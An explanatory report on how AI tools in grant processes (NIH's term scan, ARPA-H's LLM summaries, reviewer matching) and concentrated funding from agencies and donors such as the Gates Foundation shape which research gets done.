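# How automated funding decisions can change which research gets done

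## How research money is allocated and where AI enters the process

Most academic research depends on grants. A scientist writes a proposal, a funder compares it with others, and a minority of applicants get money. The funder may be a government agency, a charity or a private foundation. Most funders rely on peer review, in which other scientists judge the proposals. A funder may receive 5, 25 or more than 100 proposals for each award, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, an account of one university programme's attempts to use AI in its own grantmaking.

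Some funders now give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). The tools range from keyword searches to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a proposal and write a score or judgement. In 2025 a US government team used a chatbot to help choose which grants to cancel. Whether such tools change which research gets done depends on where in the process they are used and how much people still read and decide for themselves.

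### From priorities to termination

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, makes its largest choice before a biologist starts writing an application. The agency's leaders set priorities, and its institutes publish calls for proposals. An idea that fits no call may never reach a reviewer.

AI can help at this step by mapping what scientists already publish. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook that grew out of two years' work with 13 funders, describes how a funder can sort publications by topic, compare the result with its own grants and aim the next call at the gaps. It also suggests using predictive models, built on past projects, to help design programmes and word the calls. Using AI to draft calls came up again in March 2026, when DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions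 assess research, convened more than 40 funder representatives.

Once the proposal arrives, staff check that it meets the formal conditions and look for reviewers. Software is well suited to both tasks. A matching system compares the proposal's text with the past publications of possible reviewers and ranks them by fit; the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has developed one with machine learning. This matching can affect which proposals get funded, because a proposal's chances depend partly on who reviews it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that such a system has more data on common disciplines and may therefore favour experts from them.

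The next step is triage, an early sort that removes some proposals before full expert review. At NIH, people do this sorting. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three reviewers write a critique of each application and score it from 1 to 9, and the panel generally discusses only applications whose average score falls in the better half. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels currently discuss only 30–35% of applications. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without a discussion, but those in the lowest third cannot.

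Other funders screen applications earlier, some of them with AI. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has had AI score proposals before review. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency in the same government department as NIH, is piloting LLMs in its Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR) programme. Applicants first send a short "solution summary", and ARPA-H then encourages or discourages them from writing a full proposal. According to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, the LLMs organise and summarise that first submission and pick out key information, while human experts make all the evaluations and decisions. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* describes the same arrangement for a cardiovascular programme.

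When the biologist's proposal reaches the NIH panel, every voting member scores it after the discussion, including those who wrote no critique, and the agency averages the scores. An LLM could supply a score, a summary or a draft critique at this stage. Software can also examine reviewers' work, as at SNSF, which has trained a model on expert-labelled reports to analyse what reviewers comment on and perhaps to give them feedback.

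Programme staff weigh the score together with the written reviews and their institute's priorities, then propose a funding plan to the institute's leaders, so a good score does not guarantee an award. A numerical forecast of each project's later impact would enter at this stage, as another factor for staff to weigh.

Selection continues after the award. Staff check progress reports and approve each further year of money, so the funder has repeated chances to stop. Under NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025), institutes must run a text-analysis tool over all their ongoing projects and every application about to receive an award, looking for terms that NIH associates with work outside its director's stated priorities. If the tool finds none, the award can go ahead. Otherwise, staff must examine the project by hand and, where they see a conflict, renegotiate it with the grantee or terminate it. The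 NIH director must approve each termination. After an institute releases a grant, the agency's central system scans it again, and a central team reviews anything flagged. NIH describes the tool as a scanner for terms and does not mention an LLM.

Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026) reports that staff have not received the list of terms and that some have pieced one together from words that caused problems before. One programme director cited "diverse perspectives", for which staff must write a justification unless the grantee switches to a synonym such as "various perspectives". Such a substitution wastes time without changing the science, but NIH instructs staff that renegotiation goes beyond wording and that in most cases parts of the underlying work must change too. The scan's effect on research depends on how often that happens.

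Similar tools exist outside science. FedScoop reported that the US health department's office for child and family programmes has used Palantir software to find grants that conflict with the president's executive orders on diversity.

### How much the tool decides

Funders can give the same software four different degrees of influence over a decision. A tool *informs* when a person reads the proposal and treats the output as one more piece of evidence. It *ranks* when it orders proposals that people then work through. It *filters* when proposals below a cutoff are dropped without anyone reading them. It *decides* when its output determines the outcome.

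Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe a similar scale based on how involved people are. People can be "in the loop", judging and intervening; "on the loop", supervising without taking part in the decision; or out of the loop altogether. For screening proposals, they recommend a support tool that reviewers can override rather than an automated filter.

How much influence a model has on funding decisions depends on staff workload as much as on the system's design. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 proposals. If staff read all of them, the ranking is just one more piece of information, but if they only have time to read the top 300, the ranking has filtered out the other 700, however the funder's policy describes its role.

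The ARPA-H pilot is hard to classify for this reason. A reviewer who reads the summary instead of the submission sees only what the model included, so even what seems like the mildest form of help could affect the outcome. A weak summary of a strong idea could be enough to discourage a full proposal. ARPA-H did not specify in its public statement whether a person reads every submission in full. The answer would be better evidence of how much the agency delegates to the model than its assurance that humans decide.

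NIH's text scan in effect decides whether a project is aligned when it finds no flagged terms, since the award may then proceed. When it does find flagged terms, it only informs the people who take over the decision. As a result, a missed term has no consequence for the grantee at that stage, while a false alarm causes delay and may require rewriting the project.

### Projects, portfolios and what would otherwise have been funded

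A research portfolio is the whole set of projects a funder supports, seen as a distribution over topics, methods and people. Setting a portfolio is a different decision from judging whether one proposal is better than another. It involves deciding, for example, how much of the budget should go to infectious disease, how many risky projects the funder can carry, or how many awards should go to early-career researchers. A funder can be very good at choosing between proposals and still end up with a portfolio that nobody would have picked.

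NIH is shifting weight from review scores to staff judgement in deciding which applications to fund. In November 2025 it announced a unified funding strategy that discourages its institutes from funding mainly by numerical score. *NIH Announces Implementation Plan for Unified Funding Strategy* (Seger, 2025) lists a range of topics among the strategy's five tenets. In August 2026 the agency proposed to stop releasing final scores. Staff would see only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". NIH argues that scores are imperfect at telling applications apart and that staff should weigh the wider portfolio. The proposal would give programme staff more discretion, so any portfolio analysis they rely on would have more influence.

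AI's effect on which research gets done can usefully be defined as the difference between the portfolio a funder supports with an AI tool and the one it would have supported without it, given the same budget and applicants. A change in topics over time is not enough to show this effect, since topics rise and fall anyway. The baseline is what human reviewers would have chosen, with their own errors and caution, rather than an ideal portfolio.

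A small calculation shows why such a difference is hard to notice. If a topic attracts *n* applications in a round, and the tool changes their chance of funding from *p* to *p′*, the topic's number of grants changes by *n*(*p′* − *p*). For example, a funder might make 200 awards from 1,000 applications, 100 of them on one unusual topic. If the tool lowers that topic's chance from 20% to 16%, the topic gets 16 grants instead of 20. The other 900 applications share the 4 extra grants, and their success rate rises from 20% to 20.4%.

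Nobody involved would notice anything odd. Of the 100 applicants on the unusual topic, 84 are rejected, and 80 would have been rejected anyway. None can tell whether they are among the extra four, and the reviewers can give a plausible reason for each refusal. The funder's statistics for the round would show little, because the number of grants on a topic of this size varies by about four from round to round by chance. Over ten rounds, the loss adds up to 40 grants against a chance variation of about 13, so a careful analyst could detect it. But the analyst would need to know *p*, which nobody observes once the tool has replaced the old process.

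The calculation covers only selection among a fixed set of proposals. NIH's renegotiations change the content of projects that still receive money, and ARPA-H's discouragement may lead a team not to write a full proposal. A count of awards and rejections would not show the changes to funded projects, and it would omit the unwritten proposals unless the funder also tracked first submissions.

### Why funders automate

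The plainest reason is the growing number of applications. Across 12 funders in six countries, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Those figures come from *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, which summarises a comment in *Nature* by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) published the summary, as well as the handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues. The growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If both totals cover the same funders, applications grew by about a third in 2025 alone. With a fixed number of awards, a 57% rise in applications cuts a 20% success rate to under 13%.

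AI is an obvious possible cause of the increase in applications. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can draft a full application from a researcher's papers and the text of the call. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees argues that the marginal cost of an application falls to zero. The increase began soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and Wilsdon considers it likely that generative AI accounts for a significant portion. The timing is weak evidence, however, and Rees and Wilsdon concede that nobody can yet pinpoint the link, as Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports. Tighter finances and fewer opportunities in some areas also push researchers to apply more often, according to Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant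 assessment reform*.

The proposals are also harder to tell apart. Times Higher Education, quoting the same analysis, reports that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. When nearly every proposal meets the threshold, panels have less basis for choosing between them, and Rees and Wilsdon expect the choices to be largely arbitrary. They propose that funders use more AI to compare applicants' careers and shortlist those whose record matches their claims, but they warn that such systems could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

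Meanwhile, the capacity to review proposals has shrunk, at least in the United States, for reasons unrelated to AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, lost 43 days to a government shutdown in 2025. In a memo to its staff, NSF (2025) described a significant backlog and a much smaller workforce. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that NSF then cut the minimum number of reviewers for most proposals from three to two. NIH missed many review meetings during the same shutdown and now has more than 35,000 applications waiting for one round. It expects that round to exceed its record of 33,640 by a wide margin.

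Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), aims to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031. Salmon recalls that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told members of parliament the organisation had "gulped" at the target. From October 2026, UKRI is introducing eight measures to speed up decisions and reduce the work for applicants and reviewers.

Two of UKRI's eight measures should reduce the number of proposals. UKRI will limit applications more often where it expects many, and it will concentrate its money for government and societal priorities on larger and longer awards. Two more measures change who assesses proposals. UKRI will make wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, and it will test triage by its own staff, who could reject a proposal before peer review. Programme directors will have more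 freedom to choose how proposals are assessed. Higher-risk awards may require an in-person check, such as an interview, and UKRI will try weighting its criteria to balance excellence against the strategic aims of a call. Only the eighth measure concerns assessment by AI, and it starts with a trial on past applications.

Automation is one of several responses, and the others can redirect research too. A cap on applications per university moves part of the selection to universities, where staff may have less experience of it, Salmon notes. Larger awards may suit some fields badly, an objection the head of the British Academy has raised for the humanities and social sciences. Measuring the effect of AI at a funder like UKRI will therefore require separating it from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

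### What funders allow

Most of the written rules govern reviewers. The earliest strict one in this group is NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), which bars reviewers from using LLMs to analyse applications or write critiques. Reviewers must sign an agreement to follow the ban. NIH cites confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee where an uploaded proposal goes or who will use it later. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the ban and also limits the number of applications per investigator, because AI made mass submission easy. NSF gave the same reason for caution in its *Notice to Research Community*, finding that the generative AI tools of the time did not meet its confidentiality standards.

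The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, adds a second principle, that reviewers may not delegate evaluation. Under *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), they may not have an AI system summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full, judge its novelty or methods, draft a review for later editing, or check a finished review for missing points. These restrictions apply even to a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and leaks nothing. Reviewers may still use AI to polish or translate their text and to search for background on the topic.

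France's national research agency, ANR, adopted the same two principles in June 2026. ANR (2026) distinguishes "public" tools such as ChatGPT from "trusted" ones that keep data in Europe, and permits the latter for translation, drafting help and literature searches. Under SNSF's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews*, reviewers form their own opinion first and may then use AI to polish the text or search the literature, provided that they protect the data and disclose the use.

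Engineers and lawyers can solve the confidentiality problem, and ARPA-H describes its LLM tools as secure. A funder that objected only to data leaks would have no reason to refuse a secure in-house system. The objection to delegation would remain however secure the system was. But the ERC wrote its rules for panel members and outside reviewers, and such rules do not by themselves restrict what a funder's own staff may run.

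Funders are still cautious about using AI. Most of those at the DORA meetings prohibit it in scientific triage, and many are only at the pilot stage. Several use it to match proposals with assessors, and one has tested it for writing assessors' biographies. The Estonian Research Council (2025) stated that it used no AI at any stage of evaluation but was considering it. Funders rely largely on trust to enforce their restrictions, and enforcement gets harder as office software gains AI features that people don't think of as AI.

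Participants at the DORA meetings repeatedly distinguished low-risk administrative uses of AI from high-risk evaluative ones. This distinction is useful for deciding who should be involved, but it is a poor guide to which tools can change a funder's portfolio. Reviewer matching counts as administrative, but it affects who gets funded. At NIH, staff certify the results of the text scan during routine administrative review, and a flagged term can delay a grant that the scientific panel has already approved.

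## How public agencies steer what scientists study

An agency can change which proposals it funds without changing what scientists want to study. A biologist whose topic the agency no longer favours may switch to one it prefers, look for money elsewhere or give up research. The effect of any selection system, human or automated, therefore depends partly on how readily researchers change topics to get public money. Economists have studied this mostly in biomedicine, where NIH keeps detailed records, and their evidence is about decisions made by people, not AI.

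### The price of a change of topic

In most NIH competitions, scientists propose their own topics. The agency also issues requests for applications (RFAs), which set money aside for a subject it has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used RFAs to estimate what it costs to move a scientist to a different topic.

Myers first measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call. The comparison used the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, which gives two texts a high score when both often use the same rare terms. The data included more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them.

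Myers then modelled the decision to apply. In simplified form:

chance of applying = effect of similarity + effect of money + effect of expected rivals + other features of the scientist and the call

Comparing the first two effects shows how much extra funding makes up for a given loss of similarity. The equation has to include rivals because a generous call attracts more of them, which hides part of the money's appeal. Nobody can observe how many rivals a scientist expects, so Myers predicted the number from how close all the other scientists' research was to the call's topic. Adding this prediction raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

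Scientists needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to change their topic by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between their old and new work. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The change of topic is small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project. Developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a project of average closeness, and the virologist would need about four times the expected funding to choose it over dengue.

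Similarity to a call also mattered more than money in the raw data. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The price may partly reflect which topics NIH chooses. Agency staff told Myers they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the portfolio. If scientists had avoided those topics for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as poor prospects of a result, the estimate would overstate how much money it takes to overcome unfamiliarity alone. The scientists in the study could also still apply to the open competitions with their usual work. A researcher whose existing grant NIH flags under its 2025 text scan would otherwise lose the grant, and so might change topics for much less than $1 million a year.

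Myers found that more productive scientists pursued grants from targeted calls, which may more than offset the extra cost. The change in research direction may not last, though. According to a summary by ACSH, a US advocacy group, of the study's earlier version, many researchers went back to their main interests when the money ended.

These findings suggest that an agency shapes its portfolio mainly by choosing among scientists who already want to do different things, and much less by persuading anyone to switch. This makes selection matter more. When an unusual proposal is rejected, the agency should not expect the applicant to return with a conventional one on a topic the funder prefers, and the unusual line of work may stop.

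### What happens when a field loses its star

Scientists also consider who already dominates a topic when they choose what to study. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this through the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They used the PubMed algorithm to define a narrow subfield around each recent paper from these scientists' laboratories. They then compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive. Activity in the two groups had followed the same path until the deaths.

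Afterwards, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. The two changes roughly cancelled out within five years. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield, rather than from the star's established competitors. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the star. Their papers were also unusually influential. By the study's estimates, the number of newcomers' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

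Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so the evidence does not support the idea that they used power over grants and journals to keep others out. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. In line with this, outsiders entered in much greater numbers after the deaths of especially prominent stars. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18% in the subfields of stars with above-median NIH funding and by about 1% in the rest. Review scores would show little of this deterrence, because people who expect to lose don't apply.

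Collaborators may have kept some newcomers out of the subfield after the star's death. Among the most eminent stars, newcomers' papers rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. The study found no increase where more of them had, though that estimate is imprecise. Entry by newcomers also looked weaker where collaborators held a larger share of the subfield's NIH money. These differences are correlations, because stars weren't randomly assigned well-placed collaborators.

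The study does not show that science would be better off with fewer stars. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that a leader who keeps a young field to shared methods may help it progress. They decline to draw policy conclusions and warn against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as particle physics.

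### How the terms of a grant affect risk

Two agencies could fund the same people on the same topics and get different research, because the terms of a grant affect how freely scientists can risk failure. The best-known evidence is Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso's comparison of NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity. According to MIT Technology Review's *Measure for Measure* (2010), HHMI encouraged its investigators to take risks, supported them for five years at a time and gave them a two-year grace period if it then ended their funding. NIH grantees had shorter review cycles, committed in advance to particular results and could expect less tolerance of failure at renewal.

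Because HHMI picks outstanding scientists, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared them with NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes rather than with average NIH grantees. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records most resembled the HHMI group's. *Incentives and Creativity*, the version published in 2011, estimates that HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the top 1% most cited by 96%. The HHMI investigators also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that did less well than anything they had published before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks, and changes in the topics of their papers suggest that they were exploring new lines of work.

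The result supports HHMI's package as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of the longer time horizon, the freedom to change direction, and the generous funding. HHMI may also have chosen scientists whose promise did not yet show in their publication records.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, isolated the effect of grant length by asking academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. This makes sense, since a long grant does little to protect someone who may lose their job before it ends. Longer and larger grants both reduced the emphasis on speed. The answers describe intentions rather than behaviour, but they suggest that HHMI's results might not carry over to scientists in insecure posts.

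Repeated checks on existing grants could have the opposite effect to HHMI's terms. If an agency can stop a five-year project in any year, as NIH can after its text scan, the grant protects slow or uncertain work less than its length suggests. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has made NIH's grantees more cautious.

### How concentrated NIH funding is

If scientists mostly stay with their own topics, the number of scientists an agency supports limits how many topics it can cover. In fiscal year 2025, 10.7% of NIH's principal investigators, the scientists who lead its projects, held at least three research project grants at the same time, 3.6% held at least four, and 1.2% held at least five, according to NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) on a possible cap on grants per investigator.

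NIH has proposed limiting each investigator to two, three or four grants at once, and estimates how much money each limit would free:

| Cap per investigator | Money freed | Share of project-grant funds | Grants for other investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grants | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 grants | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 grants | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

These figures count grants rather than dollars, so a small exploratory award counts as much as a large centre grant. They do not show what share of the money goes to the best-funded tenth of investigators.

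NIH's main argument for a cap is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar given to the same scientist produces less than the one before. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, a 2020 review of 92 papers by Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen, found that most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies also found that performance levelled off, or rose more slowly, as grants grew.

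Those studies mostly count papers and citations. Ryosuke Ohniwa, Kunio Takeyasu and Aiko Hibino looked for new topics instead, in a 2023 study of Japanese public grants in the life sciences and medicine. They identified keywords that later spread quickly through the literature and counted how often grantees had used them early. Scientists with larger grants each produced more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen. These small grants also went to a wider range of researchers, including many without outstanding records.

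*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, a study of investigators at one leading US research institution, estimates that the number of papers has an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to an investigator's total funding, and that their average quality has an elasticity of −0.11. If these estimates hold, doubling an investigator's funding would produce about 26% more papers (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26), with average quality about 7% lower. The study found no point at which extra money reduced output.

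The case for a cap also depends on who would get the money instead. With an elasticity of 0.33, doubling an investigator's funding adds 26% to the number of papers they produce. Giving the second sum to a different scientist would therefore yield more papers if that scientist produced just over a quarter as many as the first investigator did with the first sum. That threshold seems low, but it extrapolates far from an estimate at one elite institution, and a new laboratory has start-up costs that an established one has already paid.

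Bertolotti, Myers and Tham reach a more mixed conclusion using a model of individual researchers' productivity. They find the present allocation moderately efficient, since researchers who should have more resources tend to have more. But the model predicts that redistributing the existing budget would raise output as much as increasing the total by about 40%. The gap between what a researcher has and what they should have is hard to predict, so a cap, which redistributes money by a simple count, would probably capture only part of that gain.

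NIH proposed an earlier grant cap in 2017 but dropped it within weeks after heavy criticism, as Kwon reported in *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*. It planned a fund for early- and mid-career scientists instead.

The new proposal has divided researchers again. In August 2026, NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* summarised nearly 3,300 responses. About 40% opposed the plan, 32% were mixed and 27% supported it. Respondents chose to take part, so these shares do not measure opinion among all scientists. FASEB (2026), a federation of US biology societies, recommended a limit of three, phased in as grants come up for renewal.

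Many objections concerned what the cap would count. About 750 responses suggested limiting dollars instead of grants. Some people on both sides expected investigators to put a colleague's name on a grant while keeping control of the work. If so, a cap could put more names on grants without giving more people control over what gets studied. Others feared that senior scientists would stop sharing grants with junior colleagues if each shared grant counted toward their limit. NIH has not decided whether to go ahead and says the comments will inform its next steps.

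### The amyloid dispute

Funding can also concentrate on one idea, even when many scientists receive it. Critics have long said this happened in Alzheimer's research. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Drug companies spent much of the next three decades trying to remove the fragment or stop its production, and one trial after another failed to help patients.

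For a 2019 investigation in the health news outlet STAT, the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had worked on other explanations for Alzheimer's disease. They said believers in amyloid had influenced which papers leading journals accepted and who received grants and tenure. The criticism intensified in 2022, when *Science* reported signs of image manipulation in a prominent 2006 paper, which had linked one form of amyloid-beta to memory loss in rats. *Nature* retracted that paper in 2024.

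Defenders reply that the field concentrated on amyloid because the evidence supported it. Rare inherited mutations that increase or alter amyloid-beta production cause Alzheimer's at an early age, and a mutation found in Iceland that reduces production appears to protect against the disease. This genetic evidence does not depend on the retracted paper, which concerned only one form of the protein.

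Later trials gave the defenders better support. Christopher van Dyck and colleagues tested lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's (*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*). Over 18 months, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline in a large trial. Critics say a difference of 0.45 points may be too small for patients or families to notice. Both drugs can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain.

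The trials are good evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease. They are much weaker evidence about whether funders backed it too heavily, because a partly correct idea can still take money from better ones. Begley's interviews are more direct evidence on that question, but scientists who lost a competition for grants are not neutral about why they lost. Competing ideas can also be crowded out without the organised suppression that some of those scientists described. If Alzheimer's research resembles the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, outsiders may have stayed away because the field's leaders looked too hard to challenge.

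Better evidence would come from the proposals NIH turned down. The critics' case would be stronger if applications on infection, inflammation or metabolism had scored worse than amyloid proposals of similar quality. NIH does not publish rejected applications, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

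## How dominant private donors have changed research fields

NIH answers to Congress and funds research under published procedures, while a private foundation can choose its own subjects. In a small field, a foundation may also supply much of the money. The Gates Foundation has done so in parts of global health since about 2000. In AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, one funder has provided most of the philanthropic money for years. People made the funding decisions in both fields, so these cases are evidence about the effects of concentrated money and only indirect evidence about selection by AI.

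### Where the Gates Foundation's money went

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) is the fullest early count of the foundation's grants. It covers 1,094 grants awarded between 1998 and 2007, worth $8.95 billion in total. In 2007 the foundation spent $1.22 billion on global health, while the annual budget of the World Health Organization (WHO) was about $1.65 billion.

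Twenty organisations shared 65% of the money. One of them, PATH, a Seattle non-profit that develops health technology, received 47 grants worth $949 million. With the foundation's help, its annual spending grew from under $20 million to over $150 million within a decade. McCoy and colleagues asked whether such an organisation is better described as the foundation's agent than as an independent grantee. Universities received $1.8 billion, and 59% of it went to eight of them.

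Of the money that did not go to international bodies, 82% went to recipients in the United States and 5% to recipients in low- and middle-income countries. In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to *The Lancet*, malaria researchers with large Gates awards called it a serious flaw to count only the first recipient, since much of the money then passes to groups in poorer countries. McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged the problem. The objection weakens their finding about geography, but 20 organisations still had a large say in where the money went next.

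### Influence without instructions

Much of the foundation's influence came from paying for things that others in the field then used, and data is the clearest example. In 2007 it gave the University of Washington $105 million to create an institute for health metrics, and it gave WHO $50 million for a separate Health Metrics Network. The university's institute now leads the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much harm each disease does.

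Such estimates affect priorities because they depend on choices about what to count. A common unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY):

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with illness × severity weight)

Suppose one disease kills 1,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years, a burden of 40,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Another leaves 200,000 people ill for a year. If that illness is given a severity weight of 0.1, its burden is 20,000 DALYs, half that of the first disease, but with a weight of 0.3 it is 60,000 and ranks above it. A funder that ranks diseases by burden relies on the chosen weight, often without noticing. The grant records show that the foundation paid both for research on diseases and for the institute's estimates, a main source of figures for judging which diseases matter, but they give no reason to think that it influenced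 those estimates.

The foundation also paid for advice and advocacy. It supported think tanks such as the Center for Global Development, which received $26 million over five years, and spent $313 million on advocacy altogether. One grant of just under $11 million helped the charity ActionAid build a network to monitor and lobby European governments. The foundation's overview, *Global Health Program*, openly lists policy and advocacy as a programme area alongside malaria and polio. Scientific meetings received much less. McCoy and colleagues put them in a category with training, awards and general support that made up 1.6% of the total.

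Other funders' money followed the Gates Foundation's. Its $750 million grant in 1999 helped launch GAVI, a partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries and now gets most of its money from governments. The foundation had representatives on the boards of many such partnerships, which gave it a say in how other funders' money was spent. It also gave WHO $336 million in 69 separate grants. McCoy and colleagues thought this added to an existing problem, since governments already gave WHO most of its money for purposes they had chosen.

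A donor can also change which research looks worthwhile by announcing a goal. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, the foundation then heavily emphasized a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. People who received it could still catch malaria but would not pass it on. Such a vaccine is attractive to a funder that wants to end transmission everywhere, but a poor investment for one that wants to protect individual patients.

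### The complaint from WHO's malaria chief

In February 2008 the New York Times published parts of a memo to WHO's director general from Arata Kochi, who ran the organisation's malaria programme (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). Kochi called the Gates Foundation's money crucial but feared that the foundation's growing dominance would stifle the diversity of views among malaria scientists and could wipe out WHO's role in making policy.

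Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were locked into a "cartel" because their research funding was linked to that of others in the group. Each had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", he wrote in a passage quoted by the New York Times, so independent reviews of proposals were getting harder to find. This could happen without the foundation putting pressure on anyone, because a scientist who harshly reviews a colleague's project may weaken the programme that pays for both of them.

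Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation rejected the argument. Tadataka Yamada, who led its health programme, told the New York Times that it encouraged outside review.

One dispute behind the memo was over giving infants a malaria drug during routine vaccination visits. Researchers backed by the foundation wanted WHO to recommend this, but Kochi considered the evidence weak. An expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine later judged the treatment worthwhile, and WHO recommended it in 2010 for African areas with moderate or high transmission. The foundation's researchers were therefore probably right on this question. Kochi's broader complaint could still be valid, because a group of scientists who protect one another's work will sometimes be protecting good work.

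Kochi was also defending his own organisation's authority, and one official's memo cannot show how often reviewers were lenient with each other. McCoy and colleagues provide some indirect support for his claim. They concluded that the foundation chose projects largely through personal networks rather than independent peer review, and could not establish how it solicited or judged individual proposals.

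### What the money bought

The case for the foundation starts with the fact that, before it existed, companies had little reason to develop new vaccines against malaria or meningitis in Africa, because the people most at risk could not pay much for them. The world spent about $84 million a year on malaria research in the late 1990s, and McCoy and colleagues credit the foundation with helping to roughly triple that amount.

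Some of the results took many years. In 2001 the foundation gave PATH $70 million to help eliminate epidemic meningitis in sub-Saharan Africa. The resulting vaccine came into use in 2010, and the type of meningitis it targets has almost disappeared from the region. A 2005 grant of $108 million paid for clinical development of a malaria vaccine, RTS,S, which WHO recommended for children in 2021. The foundation's Grand Challenges programme gave $450 million to 43 projects over five years, but Bill Gates later admitted he had expected some of them to be saving lives by then, according to KFF Health News' *New York Times Reports On Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges In Global Health*.

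*The Lancet* gave the Gates Foundation a mixed verdict in an editorial published with the 2009 analysis. The passage reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gates Foundation Impacts/The Lancet* (2009) credits the foundation with an astonishing boost to funding and a new era of scientific commitment. The foundation declined the journal's invitation to respond to the analysis.

The main criticism was that the funding was unbalanced. McCoy and colleagues estimated that at least half the money was linked to vaccination. HIV/AIDS received 18%, malaria 14% and maternal health 2%. Yet maternal conditions and mental illness together made up five of the ten leading causes of disease burden among women aged 15 to 44 in poorer countries. Critics argued that many children die because existing treatments, clean water and adequate food do not reach them, and that new technology distracts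 from this problem.

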